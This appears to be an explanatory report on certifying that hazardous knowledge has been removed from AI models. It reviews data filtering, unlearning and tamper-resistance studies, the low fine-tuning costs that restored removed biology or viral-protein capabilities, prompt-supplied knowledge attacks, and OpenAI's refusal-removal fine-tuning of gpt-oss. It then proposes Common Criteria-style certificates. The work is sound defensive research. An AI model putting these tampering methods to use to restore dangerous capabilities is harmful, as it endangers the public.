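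A filtered model is a good baseline only if the filter worked well. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. This reduced the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to guessing. If that means the model lost a third of its margin over guessing, it kept most of the measured ability. The filter may have missed some texts, or the model may have worked out answers from harmless ones.

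### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of language models that never learned the hazardous material. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text with weapons-relevant biology filtered out.

The filter had two stages. The first searched for terms that another language model had extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biosecurity forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier removed any remaining documents it classified as too close to the hazardous topics. O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing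 power as training the model.

For the first 500 billion tokens, they used only the keyword search and discarded every document it flagged, about 8%. For the last 50 billion, which contained more specialised text, the "strong" filter did the same and discarded about 9%. The "weak" filter also used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged, and discarded about 5%.

A model can score 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions by always choosing the longest option, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also turned 1,076 questions into a test without visible options, in which they compared the probabilities the model gave to each complete answer. The filtered models scored at chance on this second test, while on the multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model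 but somewhat better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss in subjects other than biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the forget set, the same documents that had supplied the keywords. They ran this attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. Each run made two passes through the documents, a total of 305 million tokens in nearly 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout.

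For comparison, they gave the unfiltered model two defences that developers apply after training. The first, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly disturbs the activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model against it. Both defences held up against ordinary prompts about as well as filtering did, and did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning.

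O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, which shows that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, as one would expect if they held no hidden knowledge to recover.

One attack, which adjusted the model's activations, did work surprisingly well against filtering. It raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the test without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the model tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

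They also tried to make models misinformed rather than only ignorant, by training them on false biology that another language model had written by altering the forget set. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false texts on the subject helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

The models were weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and they did not train any of the models to follow instructions. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from whatever the filter let through.

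### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had another model write a question about each. An expert could answer these questions from memory, but a non-expert would need the abstract. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstract, because that defence disrupts how a model processes hazardous text wherever the text comes from. But when the attacker fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

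A certificate that the weights lack certain facts can remain true even when the model uses those facts, supplied in the prompt, to help someone. If the certificate instead says that the model lacks a capability, meaning that it can't do something even under the best elicitation, the evaluator must decide which documents the attacker may put in the prompt. This attack takes only the effort of finding the documents, which is close to zero for anything on the open web.

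O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it without the model. This is a good reply when a single abstract contains the answer, as in their test. It is weaker when the task is to combine many papers or explain them to someone who couldn't follow them alone, because the attacker then relies on the model's skill, which may remain after facts are filtered out.

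### Viral proteins restored for $80

In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities published a study of how long the effects of filtering last in a different kind of model, the protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model learns to fill in letters that its developer has masked, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Biologists use such models to predict how mutations will affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous pathogen. Developers typically publish the weights.

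Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a popular open model. All of them trained on about 315 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every viral protein and any other protein with a closely related sequence, about 4.8% of the database. Narrower filters removed only certain groups, such as proteins from viruses that infect humans.

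Filtering viral proteins out of the training data worked, and it affected larger models more. One test measured how well the models' predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.20 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.07 in the filtered ones. For all other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both groups.

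Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, and counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows what recovery took for the models with the strictest filter. It measures recovery by how well the models filled in masked letters in one group of viral proteins, the group that took the most compute to restore at the 650-million-parameter size. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The price for the largest model comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who assume $4 an hour for an H100 chip. The other two prices are calculated here using the same conversion.

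| Weights | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Even the largest model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of its original training. Recovery on some viruses took much less training. The model with 650 million weights had caught up on influenza A by the first check, after about $2 of computing. The recovered models were slightly worse at non-viral proteins, and they still trailed the unfiltered models on a few sets of mutations.

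These models were not trained on the viral proteins, so they are the never-trained baseline, and their cost ratio is 1 by definition. An unlearning method that only reproduced the effect of filtering would have been no harder to undo.

The study's cost estimate could be too high or too low. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested only one kind of attack, so a cheaper one may exist. They did not count the cost of finding suitable sequences, though most viral protein data is public. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The cost rose with model size, and they think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept growing in proportion to the number of weights, a model a hundred times larger than their largest would cost about $8,000 to restore, which many attackers could afford. However, they tested only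 three sizes, which is too few to make this projection reliable.

Other biological models show similar weaknesses. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, fine-tuning on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans partially restored the missing capabilities. Some may never have been missing, since leaving out data on a subject doesn't guarantee that a model will learn nothing relevant to it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that simple linear probes could elicit signs of dangerous capability that may already be present in pretrained models' activations.

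### The price of undoing Deep Ignorance

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The four fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. A single attack on all the weights would therefore take close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They conclude that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

This is hard to reconcile with a University of Oxford press release (2025), in which Casper, one of the developers, said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments support only the narrower claim that the model resisted the attempts the researchers made. O'Brien and colleagues concede in the paper that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more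 at little extra cost.

The estimate of $100 may be too low. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted that much training. The $50 pays for the training, but it may recover only part of the performance. Ten times as much training would still cost only about $500, but the attacker would have to repeat the same documents many more times or find new ones.

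Data is probably the larger expense. Maiwald and colleagues say their estimate assumes a suitable dataset is readily available, which may not always be true. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's texts and test questions together cost over $200,000 to produce, and suggest that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. The $200,000 includes test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, but WMDP is only a proxy, and genuinely dangerous texts may be much harder to collect. Nobody has yet measured how data quality affects the attack's success.

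The other caveat is that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model, but this is a weak basis for a certificate. GovAI notes that such fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, and the title of its paper suggests that coding agents are changing the risk. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) similarly expects agents to get better at recreating biological models from limited public information.

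### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

A practical drawback of filtering is that the developer must decide what to leave out before spending the pretraining budget. Several newer methods aim for the same result without filtering all the data first.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output in both languages was almost identical to that of the English-only model. Judged by its output, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

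A third network started from random weights and was trained to copy the English-only model's output. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. All three models behaved the same before the attack, so the bilingual model must have relearned Korean faster because of what was still in its weights.

A developer can make relearning harder by unlearning a capability in the ordinary way, then distilling the unlearned model into a new network. The new network starts from random weights and learns only from the old model's output, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that never appears in that output. In experiments with Korean and with multiplication and division, distillation made three unlearning methods, including RMU, more resistant to relearning. Some of the distilled models relearned almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. RMU gained less on arithmetic, where the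 model it produced was a poor teacher and unlearning had already damaged the skills it was supposed to keep.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned weights instead of discarding them, then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, nothing changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, the developer starts again from random weights. Larger values of α made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing, and the developer needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

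The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. It slowed relearning of WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity material but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in the original pretraining.

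Even if unlearning succeeded completely, teaching the capability again would cost only as much as teaching it to a model that had never learned it. For the protein models, that was at most $80.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Another approach is to control where in the network the knowledge is stored. In Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the hazardous subject. Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights. The developer switches these weights off for some of the harmless text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

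On the Wikipedia task, this model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered baseline. The method used to produce it made training 5% or 6% less efficient.

The method also tolerates labelling errors, which are a serious problem for filters. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the developer deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about 965,000 Spanish tokens.

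Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related design, GRAM, in models with up to 5 billion weights. They added a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Virology text always trains the virology module and only sometimes changes the rest of the network. A host could leave the module on for vetted virologists and switch it off for everyone else, without training two models. A developer who publishes the weights would have to remove the module first and keep it secret.

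With its modules removed, GRAM stayed close to a filtered model at every size. It did better than filtering when only half the training text had labels. In that case, the filtered model's knowledge of the sensitive subjects matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while GRAM's matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through.

Roland and colleagues tested relearning only mildly, fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used. They acknowledge that this simulates a limited attacker and that more data should partly restore the capability even in filtered models. They also measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, which only indirectly shows what someone could do with them.

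Both designs require the developer to plan for removal before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge after pretraining from models that already divide their layers into many "experts" and send each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them by further training, and then deletes them. It finishes with a light application of RMU to remove what remains. On the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning raised the biosecurity score from 32.4% to 42.8% after REX, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% after RMU alone.

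This result shows that a developer can keep improving such a model without bringing the hazard back, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to teach the capability again. In the REX pipeline, the developer puts the removable experts back before this fine-tuning and removes them afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge during training. Someone who downloads the public model would train it without those experts. The fine-tuning was also ordinary training for general use, not an attempt to teach the model hazardous biology.

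### Removed, but not safe to release

The cost ratio helps a certifier judge whether a capability has been removed. To judge whether the model is safe to release, the certifier needs different evidence: the total resources the attack requires (including data and skill), what the restored model would let someone do, and whether the attacker could get the same help from a model that is already public.

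AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. The protein study shows why filtering isn't enough. A developer could truthfully certify that the 3-billion-weight model had never been trained on viral proteins, but anyone with public sequences and $80 could still train it on them.

Leaving knowledge out of a model has one clear advantage over hiding it, because the attacker has to supply the missing information. When unlearning has only hidden the knowledge, training on harmless text can bring it back, and Che and colleagues undid most of the methods they tested in 16 fine-tuning steps or fewer. A well-meaning user might do the same by accident. If the knowledge was filtered out of the training data, training on harmless text is unlikely to produce it, whether by accident or in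 a deliberate attack.

How much filtering helps depends on who can get the data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so an attacker can retrain a filtered protein model on them for a small computing cost. If hazardous texts are hard to get, filtering could stop nearly everyone who lacks them. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. When they filtered out only certain viral families, the models became worse mainly at those families and did not readily generalize from other viruses to make up the loss. An attacker would therefore need data on the filtered family, and restricting access to that data could protect a model that filtering alone does not.

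## Certificates that state the attacker's means

Makers of smartcards and other security products can already get certificates that state how strong an attacker the product should withstand. These certificates follow the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408). A laboratory tests the product, and an oversight body checks the laboratory's work. Certifiers of unlearned models could borrow much of this format. So far, developers who publish powerful weights have instead tested whether their model would add to the danger from models that are already public.

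### How the Common Criteria score an attack

Evaluators rate an attack by its "attack potential", a total of points for what the attacker needs. The standard's evaluation manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), lists five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day: 0 | Over six months: 19 |
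| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Critical secrets that only a few people know: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | At least a month of access, or 100 samples: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of bespoke equipment: 9 |

If *P*(*a*) is the total for attack *a*, a product passes at a given level when

$$\min_{a \,\in\, \text{successful attacks}} P(a) \ge \tau$$

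where τ is the threshold for that level. The levels run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and evaluators also search harder for weaknesses at the higher ones.

| Level | Attackers the product must resist | Threshold τ | How evaluators look for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | 10 | Search public information |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 | Also consider common kinds of weakness, without a fixed plan |
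| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | 14 | Concentrate on parts of the design that worry them |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | Work through all the design evidence methodically |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | The same, against stronger attackers |

A product fails if even one attack rated below the threshold succeeds. In the manual's example, a product being evaluated for AVA_VAN.5 fails because of a single attack rated at 21 points. This rule avoids the averaging that made the first TAR results look better than they were.

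A product can also pass with known weaknesses. If an attack works but needs more points than the threshold, the manual calls the weakness "residual". By analogy, a certifier could truthfully certify a model that still contains a dangerous capability if the certificate states how strong an attacker must be to recover it.

### Credit for secrecy

This scoring gives a product points for keeping its design secret, though under a strict reading of Kerckhoffs's principle it would get none. If an attack requires restricted information, which a company shares only under a confidentiality agreement, the product gets 3 points. Sensitive information, which only certain teams inside the company can see, is worth 7. Critical secrets are worth 11, enough on their own to meet the threshold for the two lowest levels.

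The departure is smaller than it looks, because the points reflect how hard the information is to get, and evaluators can still use it. At the two highest levels, they use all the design evidence the developer must supply. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has rules for calculating attack potential when evaluators use "samples with known secrets". Certifiers of hosted models could use the weights in the same way.

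One part of the Common Criteria is harder to apply to unlearning. The manual excludes attacks that exploit a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm itself, so evaluators check only whether the product implements the algorithm correctly. That is reasonable for a cipher such as AES, which cryptographers have studied for decades. No unlearning method has had comparable scrutiny, so a certifier has to test both the method and how the developer applied it.

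### Scoring an attack on an unlearned model

Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's lost score by fine-tuning it on ten harmless examples. Suppose that the weights were public and a proficient person could do this within a day on standard equipment. The attack would then get 3 points for expertise and none for the other factors, a total too low for any level.

If the same model were hosted and the developer guarded its weights as a critical secret, the attack would score 14, and the model could pass at AVA_VAN.3. If the weights were only "sensitive", the attack would score 10, enough only for AVA_VAN.2. Publishing the weights would return the score to 3 without any change to the model.

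The scale also shows why data matters for models that never learned the hazardous material. Suppose a biologist and a machine-learning expert need two months to collect suitable texts and train a filtered model on them. The attack scores 15 points, 7 for the time and 8 for the mixed expertise. If they publish the texts, a proficient person might repeat the attack in a day, which would score only 3.

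These scores are only illustrations. The manual states that its values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology. Smartcard evaluators have adapted the values, and GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, compares their scale with the general one. The smartcard scale assigns separate points for finding an attack and for exploiting it. This would suit open-weight models, because an expert might spend months finding an attack, and then anyone could download the altered model in minutes. GlobalPlatform also notes that connected devices often get regular patches, while smartcards often can't be patched. Hosted models are like connected devices in this respect, and open-weight models are like smartcards.

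### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect harmful data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker can't train a model of this quality from scratch.

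The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its other abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and answer questions from several datasets, including WMDP. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

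The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing, but human experts were still better at debugging protocols. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the others. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing.

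The cybersecurity training had little effect. Every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They point out that someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, while someone attacking a live system would risk detection. The Common Criteria cover this difference under "opportunity".

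OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Once trained not to refuse, the two models did about equally well on biology. Someone certifying removal would also need to try further pretraining on the filtered documents. Wallace and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that it might have made the model more capable.

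### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes evaluations by the company, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities". One of the four, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

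Thinking Machines Lab concluded in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. The evidence included results from versions of the model with refusals suppressed. The card gives the verdict on dangerous capabilities but not the scores or the attacker's budget behind it.

Inkling was a straightforward case. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 29.7% without tools, compared with 40.1% for GLM 5.2, an open-weight model already available. But the company did not treat trailing other models as sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

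Thinking Machines describes reducing dangerous capabilities, through data selection or later training, as an open research question, and did not claim to have removed any. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, it asks researchers how safeguards degrade with an attacker's "time, data, or optimization effort". A good certificate would report how much the safeguard degrades as these increase.

### Added risk and removal

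Both companies judged added risk, also known as marginal risk. Let *V*(*m*, *B*) be the best score an attacker with budget *B* can get from model *m* after changing its weights. The added risk is then roughly

$$\Delta(B) = V(m_{\text{new}}, B) - \max_{m \,\in\, \text{public models}} V(m, B)$$

A certificate of removal would instead compare the new model with a never-trained baseline. The two comparisons can give opposite results. If every public model can already help with a dangerous task, a new model with the same ability may add no risk. A developer might also remove a capability completely and still add risk, if the new model is easier to retrain than any model already available.

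OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so their comparison probably underestimated the rivals and overestimated the added risk.

Added risk is relevant to a release decision, because withholding a model protects nobody from an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere. But the standard loosens as public models become more dangerous. If developers tolerate an increase of two points over the best public model, then after ten such releases the best public model could be 20 points more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

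*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticises OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target", tied to the company's own framework and lacking external oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The criticism about oversight needs some qualification because SecureBio helped to test gpt-oss, but OpenAI still set the standard and made the decision. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by the same three writers, notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and each such release raises the baseline for everyone else.

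### What official texts require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act, though they may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission could start enforcing the rules from 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign the code's safety and security chapter must always assess four kinds of risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these include weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations.

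The code requires signatories to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. Signatories must also take into account how they will release and distribute the model. A hosted model and an open-weight model can therefore need different degrees of robustness, which supports writing different certificates for them. The code's example safeguards include data filtering and refusal training but not unlearning, though it allows for "other emerging safety mitigations".

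Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix that requires evaluators to match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model, for instance by fine-tuning it. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that outside evaluators should get access to things like activations and gradients.

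The code treats theft separately. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including outsiders and insiders, and maintain that security until they publish or securely delete the weights. They are exempt from these security requirements if a more capable model is already available for download, so the reasoning about added risk applies here too. Signatories must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A certificate's expiry terms could likewise state the conditions under which the certificate would no longer hold.

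The American counterpart is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1. These voluntary guidelines were issued as a second public draft in January 2025, and a March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still describes them as a draft. They apply to the risk a model adds. They recommend that evaluators fine-tune the model to get its best performance, and allow for any gap between their own resources and a real attacker's. Evaluators should consider every level of access, from an API to the weights, and find the lowest one at which an attack succeeds. They should also record their expertise, resources, access and time, which is most of what a certificate needs.

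The draft's position on theft is close to Kerckhoffs's view of secrets. A developer that relies on a model's confidentiality to prevent misuse should build the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of unauthorised access.

The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the government said this work was mainly about security risks to AI, not wider safety or the cyber risks that stem from AI. The work is therefore relevant to whether someone can steal a model, but not to whether the thief could restore an unlearned capability.

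The EU requirement on robustness and the American recommendations on testing leave developers to decide how many fine-tuning steps, how much data and how much computing power a safeguard must withstand. They also don't state when a developer may describe a capability as removed, or require a comparison with a model that was never trained on the removed material.

### A sample certificate

The certificate below is for an imaginary chatbot, and all its figures are invented. The developer has made the chatbot unlearn how to troubleshoot virology experiments. The evaluator measures this ability with 500 private questions that require written answers. Before unlearning, the chatbot answered 62% of them correctly. The developer has also trained a similar model without the virology material, to serve as the never-trained baseline.

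| | Hosted version | Open-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | No prompt attack we tried scored above 25% | No attack we tried that cost less than $2,000 scored above 25% |
| **Attacker's access** | Can send prompts, with the host's filters off; knows the unlearning method | Can also read and change the weights; has no copy of the original model |
| **Data** | Up to 50 pages of public papers in each prompt | Also 20,000 virology documents for training, none with answers to the test |
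| **Compute and people** | 200,000 prompts; six specialists for four weeks | Up to $10,000 of computing per attack; six specialists for eight weeks |
| **Attacks tried** | Handwritten jailbreaks, long conversations, translation, automated prompt search | The same, plus fine-tuning on harmless and hazardous text, pruning, compression, changes to activations, and an attack designed for this unlearning method |
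| **Baseline** | 17% under the best attack | 50% after $8,000 of training |
| **Result** | 19% under the best attack | 50% after $7,000 of training; cost ratio about 0.9 |
| **Not covered** | Stolen weights; fine-tuning by customers | Attackers with better data or more money |
| **Expiry** | After six months, or at once if the developer changes the model, sells fine-tuning or loses the weights | After twelve months, or once someone finds an attack that disproves the claim |

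The full record should also list the settings and random seeds for each attack, so that readers can judge whether the search was as thorough as TamperBench's. A score of 19% on 500 questions has a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way, so the hosted model is probably below the 25% threshold against the attacks tried.

If the developer had used RMU alone, the open-weight version would probably look much worse. The cheapest attack might cost a few dollars, with a cost ratio near zero. The certifier could still issue the hosted version, as long as the prompt attacks failed and the certificate didn't claim the knowledge was gone from the weights.

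Even with a ratio of 0.9, the weights may not be safe to publish, since an attacker could teach the capability again for $7,000.

The baseline is the most impractical part, because a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on pretraining is unlikely to repeat it for a comparison. It could compare smaller versions of the two models, but would have to assume the ratio stays similar at full size. Without any baseline, the certificate can report what attacks cost but can't give a ratio, which makes a claim of removal much weaker.

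Expiry also works differently for the two versions. When a hosted model's certificate expires, the host can stop serving the model until someone retests it. An expired certificate for an open-weight model is only a warning not to rely on the old figures. Those figures could become outdated quickly. If the cost of the attack halved every year, $7,000 would fall to $875 in three years. The attack may also require less skill, since GovAI reports that coding assistants are reducing the experience people need to fine-tune biological models.

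Publishing the full record could help attackers. OpenAI gave only a general description of how it fine-tuned gpt-oss and kept the altered weights private. A certifier could similarly publish the table but share the exact data and settings only with regulators and other evaluators. This would make the result harder for outsiders to check, so a second team should repeat the attacks before the developer publishes any weights.

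### Will people read "certified" as "safe"?

A buyer may see the word "certified" and never look at the table. Existing security certificates already encourage this by summarising the attacker in a word or two. ETSI's *Vulnerability Assessment extension for TVRA* (2025) explains that, under EU rules, a "substantial" level of assurance concerns attackers with limited skills and resources, and a "high" level those with significant ones. Both levels aim to minimise known risks, not to eliminate them. A buyer might easily think a product rated "high" is secure against everyone.

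Research institutions have made similar mistakes with no certificate involved. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of WMDP and the University of Oxford's press release on *Deep Ignorance* both claimed more than the experiments had shown. A procurement officer or a minister can't be expected to do better than the people closest to the research.

Refusing to issue certificates wouldn't stop developers from making broad claims, and it would leave buyers without a document to check those claims against. It would be better to put the limit in the certificate's title. "Resists prompt attacks; not tested for stolen weights" is harder to mistake for a guarantee of safety than "Certified unlearned". The open-weight version could be titled "Capability restored for $7,000", which is accurate and would alert people to the risk.

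Regulators could also keep certification separate from permission to release a model. Under the Common Criteria, a bank has to decide for itself which attackers to worry about, then choose a product that has passed at a suitable level. A government could likewise decide how much protection a published model needs and compare that with the attacker's means stated on the certificate.

The objection is much more serious for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because no one can undo a release that a regulator allowed after misreading a certificate. In the title of an open-weight model's certificate, the certifier should give the price of the cheapest successful attack instead of using the word "removed", even when the cost ratio is close to 1.
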